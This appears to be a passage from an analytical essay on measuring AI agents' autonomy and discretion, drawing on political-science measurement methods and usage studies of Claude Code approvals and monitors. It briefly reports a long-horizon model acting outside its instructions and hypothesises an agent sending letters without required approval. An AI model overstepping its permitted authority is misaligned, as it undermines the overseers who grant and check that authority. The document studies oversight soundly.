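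Researchers can also calculate weights from data instead of making these judgements. According to Franchino and colleagues, Gastinger and Dür's 2021 index of the Commission's discretion in external relations weights its five indicators by how often they appear. This method would work badly for stakes, because an office agent might order stationery every week and delete a client's only copy of a drawing once, and the deletion could matter more than all the orders combined.

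Someone therefore has to choose the weights. The firm is a natural choice if it only wants to compare versions for its own use, because it knows what a mistaken payment would cost. But its weights would reflect its own losses. A client may care far more about routine emails than the firm does, because the agent could send the client's private details to the wrong person. The company that sells the agent would be a worse choice, since it could make its product look safer by giving low weights to the riskiest permissions.

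For comparisons between firms, a regulator or professional body could ask experts to set common weights. *Where Is Presidential Power* similarly uses experts to measure presidents' discretion. Experts would probably agree that payments matter more than meeting rooms, but they might disagree about whether to give payments a weight of 10 or 1,000. They should publish their individual weights as well as the average, so that firms can check whether an agent's rank depends on which expert's weights they use.

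## Can ordered levels be turned into a number to average or track?

Neither a company with hundreds of AI agents nor a regulator that watches many companies can follow every score separately. Both will want a single figure that shows whether the agents' authority is growing. They could average the autonomy levels, but relabelling the levels can change how the averages compare, as it did for the tanneries' grades of leather.

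### When an average is safe

Narens (1981) formalizes Stevens's rule that if a set of numbers correctly represents an ordinal scale, any strictly increasing transformation of it does too. Five levels of autonomy can therefore be labeled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 as correctly as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

Suppose one team runs two agents, at levels 1 and 5, and another team runs two agents, both at level 3. Both teams average 3. If the scale's designers relabel level 5 as level 10, the first team's average rises to 5.5 and the second team's stays at 3, although no agent has gained or lost a permission.

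Stevens thought that averaging ordered levels is wrong only to the extent that the steps between them are unequal, which partly supports the usual defense that such averages do little harm in practice. In a later passage quoted in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, he was stricter, saying that an average has its usual meaning only if the data are more than ordinal. The steps between autonomy levels look very uneven. On the user-role scale, for example, moving from L4 to L5 removes the user's last approvals, while moving from L1 to L2 mostly changes how she shares the work.

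Some comparisons of averages hold however uneven the steps between levels are. If the share of agents at or above each level stays the same or rises, and rises for at least one level, the average will rise under any numbering that gives higher levels higher numbers. Suppose a bank has 100 agents in January. The table shows two ways their levels could change by July.

| | January | July, if the bank loosens supervision throughout | July, if the bank moves agents towards the middle |
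|---|---|---|---|
| At or above L2 | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| At or above L3 | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| At or above L4 | 20% | 25% | 15% |
| At L5 | 5% | 7% | 2% |
| Average, labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.35 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Average, labels 1, 2, 3, 10, 20 | 4.00 | 4.75 | 3.70 |

With the ordinary labels, both changes raise the average to 2.62. If the bank loosens supervision throughout, every share rises, so the average rises with any labels that keep the levels in order. If it moves agents towards the middle, fewer work at L4 and L5, and the average falls when those levels have large enough numbers. Whether the bank's agents then have more authority overall depends on how much the top levels matter compared with the lower ones, and the ordinary average treats all the steps as equal.

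The median avoids the problem, because the agent in the middle stays there whatever numbers the levels are given, as long as their order is kept. But with only five levels, the median could stay the same for years while many agents changed level.

### Is 0.4 twice as much discretion as 0.2?

The discretion index seems better suited to averages because it is continuous and has a natural zero. It starts from counts, and Stevens considered counting the foremost example of a ratio scale. A firm that lets an agent make 16 types of decision allows twice as many types as a firm that lets it make eight.

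However, types of decision are not equal units of discretion. Suppose the architects' office agent may make eight of the 20 types of decision and faces five of the ten kinds of constraint, which gives it a score of 0.20. The firm could double the score to 0.40 either by letting the agent make eight more types of decision under the same number of constraints, or by removing all five constraints and adding no powers. But nothing in the coding shows that either change doubles the agent's discretion, or that the two changes are equally large.

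Stevens suggested that if a scale would serve its purpose equally well with all its values squared, it is not even an interval scale. Squaring the discretion scores would not change a ranking of laws, because higher scores would still be higher, so a ranking needs only ordinal scores.

Whether an average rises or falls can depend on how the scores are spaced, even when their order stays the same. Suppose Congress passes two laws one year, with scores of 0.10 and 0.50, and two laws the next year that both score 0.32. The average rises from 0.30 to 0.32. If researchers square all the scores, which keeps their order, the average falls from 0.13 to about 0.10. Epstein and O'Halloran's finding that average discretion declined over the decades would hold under any spacing if the share of laws above each possible score had also declined. Otherwise, it depends on treating equal steps on the index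 as equal amounts of discretion.

### What a formula assumes about authority

Munck and Verkuilen (2002), in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Democracy*, examined how researchers had combined several features of a political system into one democracy score. They argued that the rule for combining features should follow from a theory of how the features relate to each other. By this standard, they criticized the procedures behind two of the best-known measures, from Freedom House and Polity. They also wanted researchers to publish the separate scores and check whether the results hold under a different rule.

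The same issue arises with AI agents. Suppose coders score a hospital's two agents from 0 to 1 on reach (how much an agent's tools let it affect) and on independence from approval. The ordering agent scores 1.0 for reach and 0.1 for independence, and the scheduling agent scores 0.5 for both.

| Rule | Ordering agent | Scheduling agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two scores | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Product of the two scores | 0.10 | 0.25 |
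| Lower of the two scores | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Higher of the two scores | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Averaging the scores for reach and independence assumes that more reach can make up for less independence. Multiplying them assumes that an agent needs some of each, since a zero for either makes the product zero. Taking the lower score assumes that extra reach adds nothing if the agent can't use it without approval. Taking the higher score makes sense only for a safety officer who wants a warning whenever either one is high.

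Multiplying is probably the best of these methods for measuring authority to act alone, because an agent that has no tools or needs approval for everything has no such authority, whatever its other scores. Epstein and O'Halloran's formula multiplies when it combines delegation with constraints. But it adds the constraints to each other, which implies that a duty to report can make up for a missing approval rule. Adding them is much harder to defend, even with their factor analysis.

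### Estimating a quantity nobody can observe

To avoid choosing weights by hand, some political scientists treat democracy as a latent variable, a quantity that can't be observed directly but affects things that can. In a school exam, for example, nobody can directly observe a pupil's ability at algebra, but pupils with more of it tend to answer more of the hard questions correctly.

To apply this method to AI agents, coders would first grade each agent on several features. One might be approval, with grade 0 for an agent that always needs it, 1 for one that sometimes does and 2 for one that never does. The model then assumes that each agent has an unknown position, θ, on a continuous line from less authority to more. The graded-response model, which the psychologist Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, links this position to the grades:

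P(grade k or higher) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − bₖ)))

The threshold bₖ is the position at which an agent has an even chance of getting grade k or higher. The slope a measures how sharply the feature separates agents above the threshold from agents below it. The chance of getting exactly grade k is the chance of k or higher minus the chance of k + 1 or higher.

Suppose approval has a slope of 1.5, a threshold of −1 for grade 1 and a threshold of 1 for grade 2. An agent at position 0 has an 82% chance of grade 1 or higher and an 18% chance of grade 2. Its chances of grades 0, 1 and 2 are therefore 18%, 64% and 18%. For an agent at position 1, they are 5%, 45% and 50%.

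The software estimates each agent's position from its grades. Suppose an agent can only be at −1, 0 or 1, and each is equally likely before anyone grades it. If it gets grade 2 for approval, the probability that it is at position 1 rises from 33% to 69%. If it also gets the top grade on another feature with the same slope and thresholds, the probability rises to 88%. Real models allow any position on the line and estimate the slopes and thresholds from the grades of all the agents at once. Each agent's estimate has a range around it, which is wide if the agent has few grades or if its grades conflict.

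Treier and Jackman (2008) used this approach in *Democracy as a Latent Variable*. They estimated each country's level of democracy from the graded indicators behind the Polity scale, such as how far other institutions constrain the leader, instead of adding up points. The measurement error was considerable and affected the results of studies that used democracy to explain something else. Treier and Jackman concluded that many researchers had trusted the Polity scores too much.

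The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project uses a related model to handle disagreement between coders. It generally aims to have at least five experts answer each question about a country. The model uses separate thresholds for each expert, because one may call elections "mostly fair" that a stricter one would call "somewhat unfair". It also estimates how reliable each expert is and gives less weight to the less reliable ones.

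When experts rate different countries, it is hard to tell whether a low rating reflects a strict expert or a worse country. V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate several countries. It also asks experts to rate the same short descriptions of invented countries, so any differences in their answers must come from the experts.

### Would this work for AI agents?

The data on AI agents are still far from good enough to estimate a numerical scale from ordered levels. Ten AutoGen applications have published grades on five attributes, and a graded-response model would have to use those 50 grades to estimate ten positions, five slopes and ten thresholds. None of the applications got the lowest grade for actions, so the model couldn't estimate the boundary between the lowest and middle grades for that attribute. The AI Agent Index covers 30 agents, but usually only one person filled in each field,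 so it is impossible to tell whether an entry reflects a strict coder or a tightly restricted agent.

A useful dataset would probably need hundreds of configurations, with several coders grading each one independently. The coders would have to grade some of the same real configurations and a common set of invented ones, as V-Dem's experts do. To track changes over time, they would also need to re-score some old configurations each year. Otherwise, the estimates could rise just because coders had become used to powerful agents and changed their standards.

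Even with good data, the distances between the estimates would depend on the particular S-shaped curve assumed in the formula. If a researcher stretched one part of the line and changed the curve to match, the model would fit the grades equally well, but the distances between agents would change. Narens points out that anyone who assumes a type of scale is implicitly making empirical assumptions about the thing being measured. A latent-variable model is better than an average of raw levels because its assumptions are explicit and its estimates come with a measure of uncertainty, but it doesn't prove that equal distances are equal amounts of authority.

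A more serious problem is that the model measures whatever makes the grades vary together, which may not be authority. Companies might require the most approvals for agents with the most powerful tools. The model could then put a closely supervised payment agent at one end of the line and an unsupervised chatbot at the other, and the line would mainly show how serious an agent's work is. It is reasonable to assume that one ability lies behind a student's exam answers, but an agent's authority doesn't lie behind its permissions and approval rules in the same way, because it consists of them.

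### The share at or above a level

Reporting how many cases reach a given level is much simpler. This only needs an ordinal scale, because relabelling the levels doesn't change which cases reach them.

Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, turned ordered levels into a number in September 2026 with a prototype it calls the R&D Automation Index. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes the index along with two other measurements, one of how well people oversee AI agents and one of how the company divides its computing power.

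The levels come from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), whose title refers to an American database of the tasks that make up different jobs. Epoch AI's researchers divided a frontier company's research into six categories with more than sixty tasks, and used their judgement to rate how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5.

The scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the two levels that matter most for the results. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, a system at AL5 would have to identify a problem, decide what work it required, develop and test a solution, and deploy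 it, all without a human.

Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above in August, and none was at AL5. The 90% includes the work Claude led, so Claude collaborated on at least 64% of the work without leading it.

The growth looks dramatic partly because of where the threshold is. Claude's share of led work grew at least 26-fold, but the share at AL3 or above can't have grown nearly as fast if it was already large in February, and the share at AL5 was still zero in August. A company that reports the share at only one threshold can choose the one with the most impressive or most reassuring trend. Publishing the share at every level, for every period, would prevent this and also show whether an average is safe to use.

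A share also depends on what counts as a unit of work. If Claude led 26 of 100 tasks, but those 26 were all short, it might have led only 5% of the hours. The same difficulty arises in deciding whether pens and envelopes are separate types of decision.

The ratings are the weakest part of the index. Anthropic's models made them using records of internal work, including Slack messages. A model might give Claude too much credit if the records describe Claude's output in detail but leave out the conversations in which people decided what it should do. The trend could also be partly an artefact if the company changed the rating model between February and August. Independent reviewers could check for both problems by rating a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges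 both the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measurements, but they may not be able to publish much of what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a related question, how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

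The index measures how people and AI divide work better than it measures authority. An agent that "leads" a task may still face strict limits on its actions. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. If Anthropic removed the monitor, the agents would have more authority, but the share of work they led could stay at 26%.

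### Ranking without a single number

Anyone who distrusts all these ways of combining features can use a partial ordering instead. Under this rule, which left the two hospital systems unranked, one system ranks above another only if it is at least as high on every feature and higher on at least one.

The main advantage of a partial ordering is that it doesn't depend on weights. If one agent ranks above another, it also has a higher total under any set of positive weights. Relabelling the grades in the same order doesn't change the ranking either, because the ranking depends only on which of two grades is higher.

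The drawback is that many pairs of agents can't be ranked, and the number of such pairs grows quickly as features are added. If two agents have different grades on every feature, and grades on different features are independent, the chance that one agent is higher on all n features is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. This is 50% for two features, about 6% for five and 0.2% for ten. A ranking is more likely when some grades are tied or high grades tend to occur together, which helps to explain why 18 of the 45 pairs of AutoGen applications had a clear order on five attributes.

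Partial orderings are also sensitive to coding mistakes. If one agent is higher than another on nine features but a coder wrongly grades it lower on the tenth, it no longer ranks above the other. Features that coders often disagree about can therefore make the ordering much less reliable, and it may be better to improve their definitions before using them to rank agents.

People can rank some of the unranked pairs without choosing exact weights. For example, they might agree only that an extra grade of freedom from approval matters more than an extra grade of freedom from reporting. An agent that gained a grade on approval and lost one on reporting would then rank above its earlier version, however much more approval mattered.

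Tracking each kind of authority separately could work well for one product. Suppose a library updates its agent twice in a year. In the spring, it lets the agent order books as well as recommend them, and changes nothing else. In the autumn, it stops requiring a librarian's approval for orders but cuts off the agent's internet access. The agent clearly gained authority in the spring. The library can't say whether the autumn update raised or lowered the agent's authority overall unless it decides how much internet access matters compared with approval, so it should report both changes and leave out the total.

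## Do scores taken from the design match the authority used in practice?

Suppose two project managers at a translation agency use the same AI agent with the same configuration. The agent drafts letters to clients and must get approval before sending each one. The first manager reads every letter and rewrites about a third of them. The second clicks "approve" as soon as the button appears. The agent has the same autonomy level and discretion index in both cases, but only the second manager in effect lets it decide what to tell clients.

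Formal discretion is the room for choice that the rules leave to a delegate. Actual discretion is the room the delegate has once people apply the rules in their own way. The two can differ, as when a driver stops watching the road in a Level 2 car, which the driver is supposed to supervise. Most of the instruments measure formal discretion. Feng and colleagues' levels describe how developers design an agent to work, Cihon and colleagues inspected source code, and Epstein and O'Halloran's coders read summaries of laws.

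Actual discretion can also be smaller than formal discretion. For example, the agency might let its agent file documents without asking, but a manager might still check every folder each evening.

### How people supervise Claude Code

Measuring the size of the gap requires records of use, and the companies that run AI agents hold most of them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on two sets of these records. One comes from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where researchers could follow whole sessions. The other is a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API, the service that other companies' software uses to reach Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running code or sending an email. The API covers many more kinds of work, but the researchers couldn't reliably link its calls into sessions.

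Claude Code's default settings at the time required users to approve each action, though they could switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Both groups had the same product and default, so a score based on the default would describe the new users better than the experienced ones.

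Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn runs from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Anthropic interprets the two trends to mean that beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

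This is plausible, but the figures don't show that experienced users keep as much control. The figures are for interruptions per turn, and a turn can contain many actions. If experienced users' turns contained twice as many actions as beginners' turns, experienced users would interrupt slightly less often per action, even though they interrupt a higher percentage of turns. They may also give Claude harder tasks, which need more correction.

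The figures also don't follow the same people as they learn. The approval data cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have wanted more automation from the start.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it.

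Anthropic also concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares these turns with METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly five hours. This comparison is weak evidence, as the company partly concedes, because a model might do five hours of human work in 20 minutes. A short turn can therefore still involve a lot of delegated work.

Claude also limited its own independence. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In about 35% of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. These stops affect actual discretion, but a list of permissions doesn't record them, so two models with identical permissions could leave very different numbers of decisions to their users.

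In the API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement appeared in 67% of calls for complex work, compared with 87% for the simplest tasks. These figures are rougher because Claude classified the calls, and it sometimes reported a human where there was none. It also couldn't see later review in a customer's own system or reliably tell real actions from tests. The study as a whole covers one company's models over a few months, and its best evidence concerns software, which people can test more easily than legal or medical work.

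### Later evidence

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives newer figures. Users approved 97% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. Anthropic was defending its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check, so it had a reason to stress how little attention people gave them. Still, the higher rejection rate for plans suggests that a scoring scheme shouldn't treat all approval rules alike. Approving a plan may give a person more control than approving each of the 50 commands that carry it out.

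Two independent studies asked people directly. In one, *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading carefully defeats the purpose of a fast tool if he has to click something every ten seconds.

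In the same survey, 77% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges than at other requests. A rule that requires approval for every action can therefore leave the agent with almost no discretion in practice over deletions but a good deal over web searches.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant.

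The developers also rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning, on a scale from 1 to 5. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. Levels assigned by type of work may therefore be misleading, because two people doing the same work may delegate very different amounts. Some of the variation between developers may come from the different products they used. The remaining 70% includes measurement error and differences in how each developer varies autonomy from one activity to another.

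Developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't seem to compensate with other checks. They tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they reported no more safeguards than other developers. Zheng and colleagues recommend that organisations lower an agent's permitted level where mistakes would have serious consequences. But developers of safety-critical systems in this survey reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action.

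Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither used a representative sample. They probably understate carelessness, since few people like to admit that they don't read what they approve.

How long an agent works is a less useful sign of weak supervision. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by the analytics company Jellyfish, examined Claude Code records from the company's customers in spring 2026. The median session lasted one minute, and one in a thousand lasted more than 94 minutes. In 83% of the longest turns, people were active for no more than 30% of the time. This is partly true by definition, because Jellyfish counted a turn as over whenever the user typed something. Some agents also spent most of a long run waiting. One ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated software checks to finish, which is little evidence that its user had handed over three hours of decisions.

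### The same approval rate with and without control

An approval rate of 97% could mean that people have stopped supervising, or that few of the agent's requests are objectionable. The table shows two hypothetical users who each receive 1,000 requests and correctly refuse 30.

| | Requests the user should refuse | Requests refused | Share caught | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user, reliable agent | 30 | 30 | 100% | 97% |
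| Careless user, unreliable agent | 300 | 30 | 10% | 97% |

The first user controls the agent almost completely, while the second barely controls it. Telling them apart requires knowing how many requests should have been refused, which neither the configuration nor the approval rate shows.

Political scientists had a similar argument about American agencies. Weingast and Moran's *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* listed the usual evidence that agencies were beyond Congress's control: legislators seldom held oversight hearings, gave budgets and appointments only perfunctory attention, and often knew little about what an agency did. But a legislature doesn't need to intervene if fear of punishment already makes an agency do what the legislature wants. Their later article argued that an independent agency and a dominated one usually look the same from outside, according to students' notes on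 Wikisum (*Bureaucratic discretion or Congressional control*).

Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, studied the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. In 1979, Congress publicly attacked a series of the commission's investigations, and legislation then directed its budget and activities in minute detail, according to the think tank AIER. These events could mean that the commission had run out of control until Congress noticed, but they also show that Congress had the power to punish it all along. Weingast and Moran therefore derived different predictions from the theories of bureaucratic discretion and congressional control, and tested them against the commission's decisions. They found substantial evidence that Congress had systematic influence.

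The political scientist Terry Moe objected that this approach shows how Congress could control an agency, but not that it does. He argued, according to Wikisum's *Congressional Controls of the Bureaucracy*, that legislators have reason to care about oversight only when it helps them win elections, so an agency can drift far from their wishes before anyone acts. A stop button raises the same problem, because a user who is able to intervene may be too inattentive to press it.

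McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) offered another reason a legislature might look inactive. It can search for problems itself, like a police patrol, or rely on people affected by an agency to complain, like residents who pull a fire alarm. Relying on complaints takes the legislature much less effort and leaves few traces until something goes wrong.

The manager who approves every letter unread might rely on clients' complaints as fire alarms, because a client who receives a strange letter will probably ring the agency. Complaints give her some control over later letters. They work badly if clients can't recognise the mistake, such as a mistranslated clause in a language they don't read, and they can't undo a letter that has already revealed a secret. Epstein and O'Halloran's list includes appeals procedures, so a statutory index can record some formal channels for complaint, but not whether anyone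 uses them.

The comparison with Congress is also limited because the FTC could foresee a budget cut and change its behaviour to avoid one, whereas an AI agent may behave well because of its training, regardless of what this particular user might do. A user who never intervenes may therefore get good results without having much control. One test is to change what the user wants and see whether the agent's behaviour changes too. Another is to plant harmless test requests that the user should refuse and count how many she approves.

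### What a design score leaves out

Under the user-role levels, a user who approves every request from an L4 agent without reading it is an approver by design, but takes no more part in the agent's decisions than an observer would at L5. The agent's L4 certificate still describes its design accurately, but may mislead a regulator who reads it as a description of how the agent is supervised.

Users may also find these roles hard to report. Wu and colleagues first used the five roles as answers in their questionnaire, but pilot participants found them difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a plain scale from close supervision to independent work. They tested the early version on only three people, so this is weak evidence of a problem with the wording and provides little evidence about how well experts could apply the levels.

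Code inspection depends heavily on which settings the coder treats as the agent's real ones. On 14 August, Anthropic began making automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. Users could choose either automated review or manual approval both before and after the change, so a coder would have found a large difference only by recording the default rather than the range of available settings. The default is probably a better guide to typical use, since many people never change it. Under automated review, they may see very few approval requests. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, reports that only about 7% of chats in its automatic review mode led to an interruption.

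Written limits can also be weaker than they look. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026), a study of instruction files for AI agents, points out that software enforces some approval checkpoints, while others exist only as instructions. If a file includes an instruction to ask before deleting anything, a coder might record an approval rule even though the agent could delete files without asking. A careful coder would record enforced and unenforced checkpoints separately.

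A discretion index gives an approval rule full weight regardless of how people apply it. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. When participants could write standing rules in advance, they mostly chose to have the agent ask them each time. A coder reading those rules would have concluded that the agent was tightly constrained. Yet across the whole experiment, participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

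A measure based on use could replace some of these assumptions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. This measure resembles a delegation ratio, but it counts the decisions made in each session instead of the types of decision the agent was permitted to make.

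The share of decisions Claude makes also depends on how decisions are counted. If Claude makes three of ten planning decisions and eight of ten execution decisions in a session, its share is 11 of 20, or 55%. If the model splits the same execution work into 40 smaller decisions and Claude still makes 80% of them, its share rises to 35 of 50, or 70%. Reporting planning and execution separately, as Anthropic does, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

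Records of use also miss authority that an agent has not yet used. An agent with permission to delete a customer database has that authority even if it has never deleted anything, and the permission may matter more than everything in its log. The agent's configuration does show unused permissions, so usage data can't replace it.

### Authority given and power taken

An AI agent can also do things that nobody permitted. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that a model built for long tasks had acted outside its instructions during limited internal use. The company paused access, added safeguards and later restored limited access.

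Neither an autonomy level nor a discretion index would record such an event, because both describe authority that a principal has given. If the office manager with the 20,000-euro limit forged the finance director's signature on a larger order, she would be taking a power the firm never gave her, so a measure of her discretion under the firm's rules would correctly stay the same. But the firm would need to look beyond those rules to judge the danger she posed.

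The two are harder to tell apart when the principal finds out and does nothing. Suppose the translation agency's agent starts sending reminders without approval, and the manager notices but lets it continue because clients pay faster. After a few months, most people would say that she had given it permission, even though the configuration file still required her approval for every letter.
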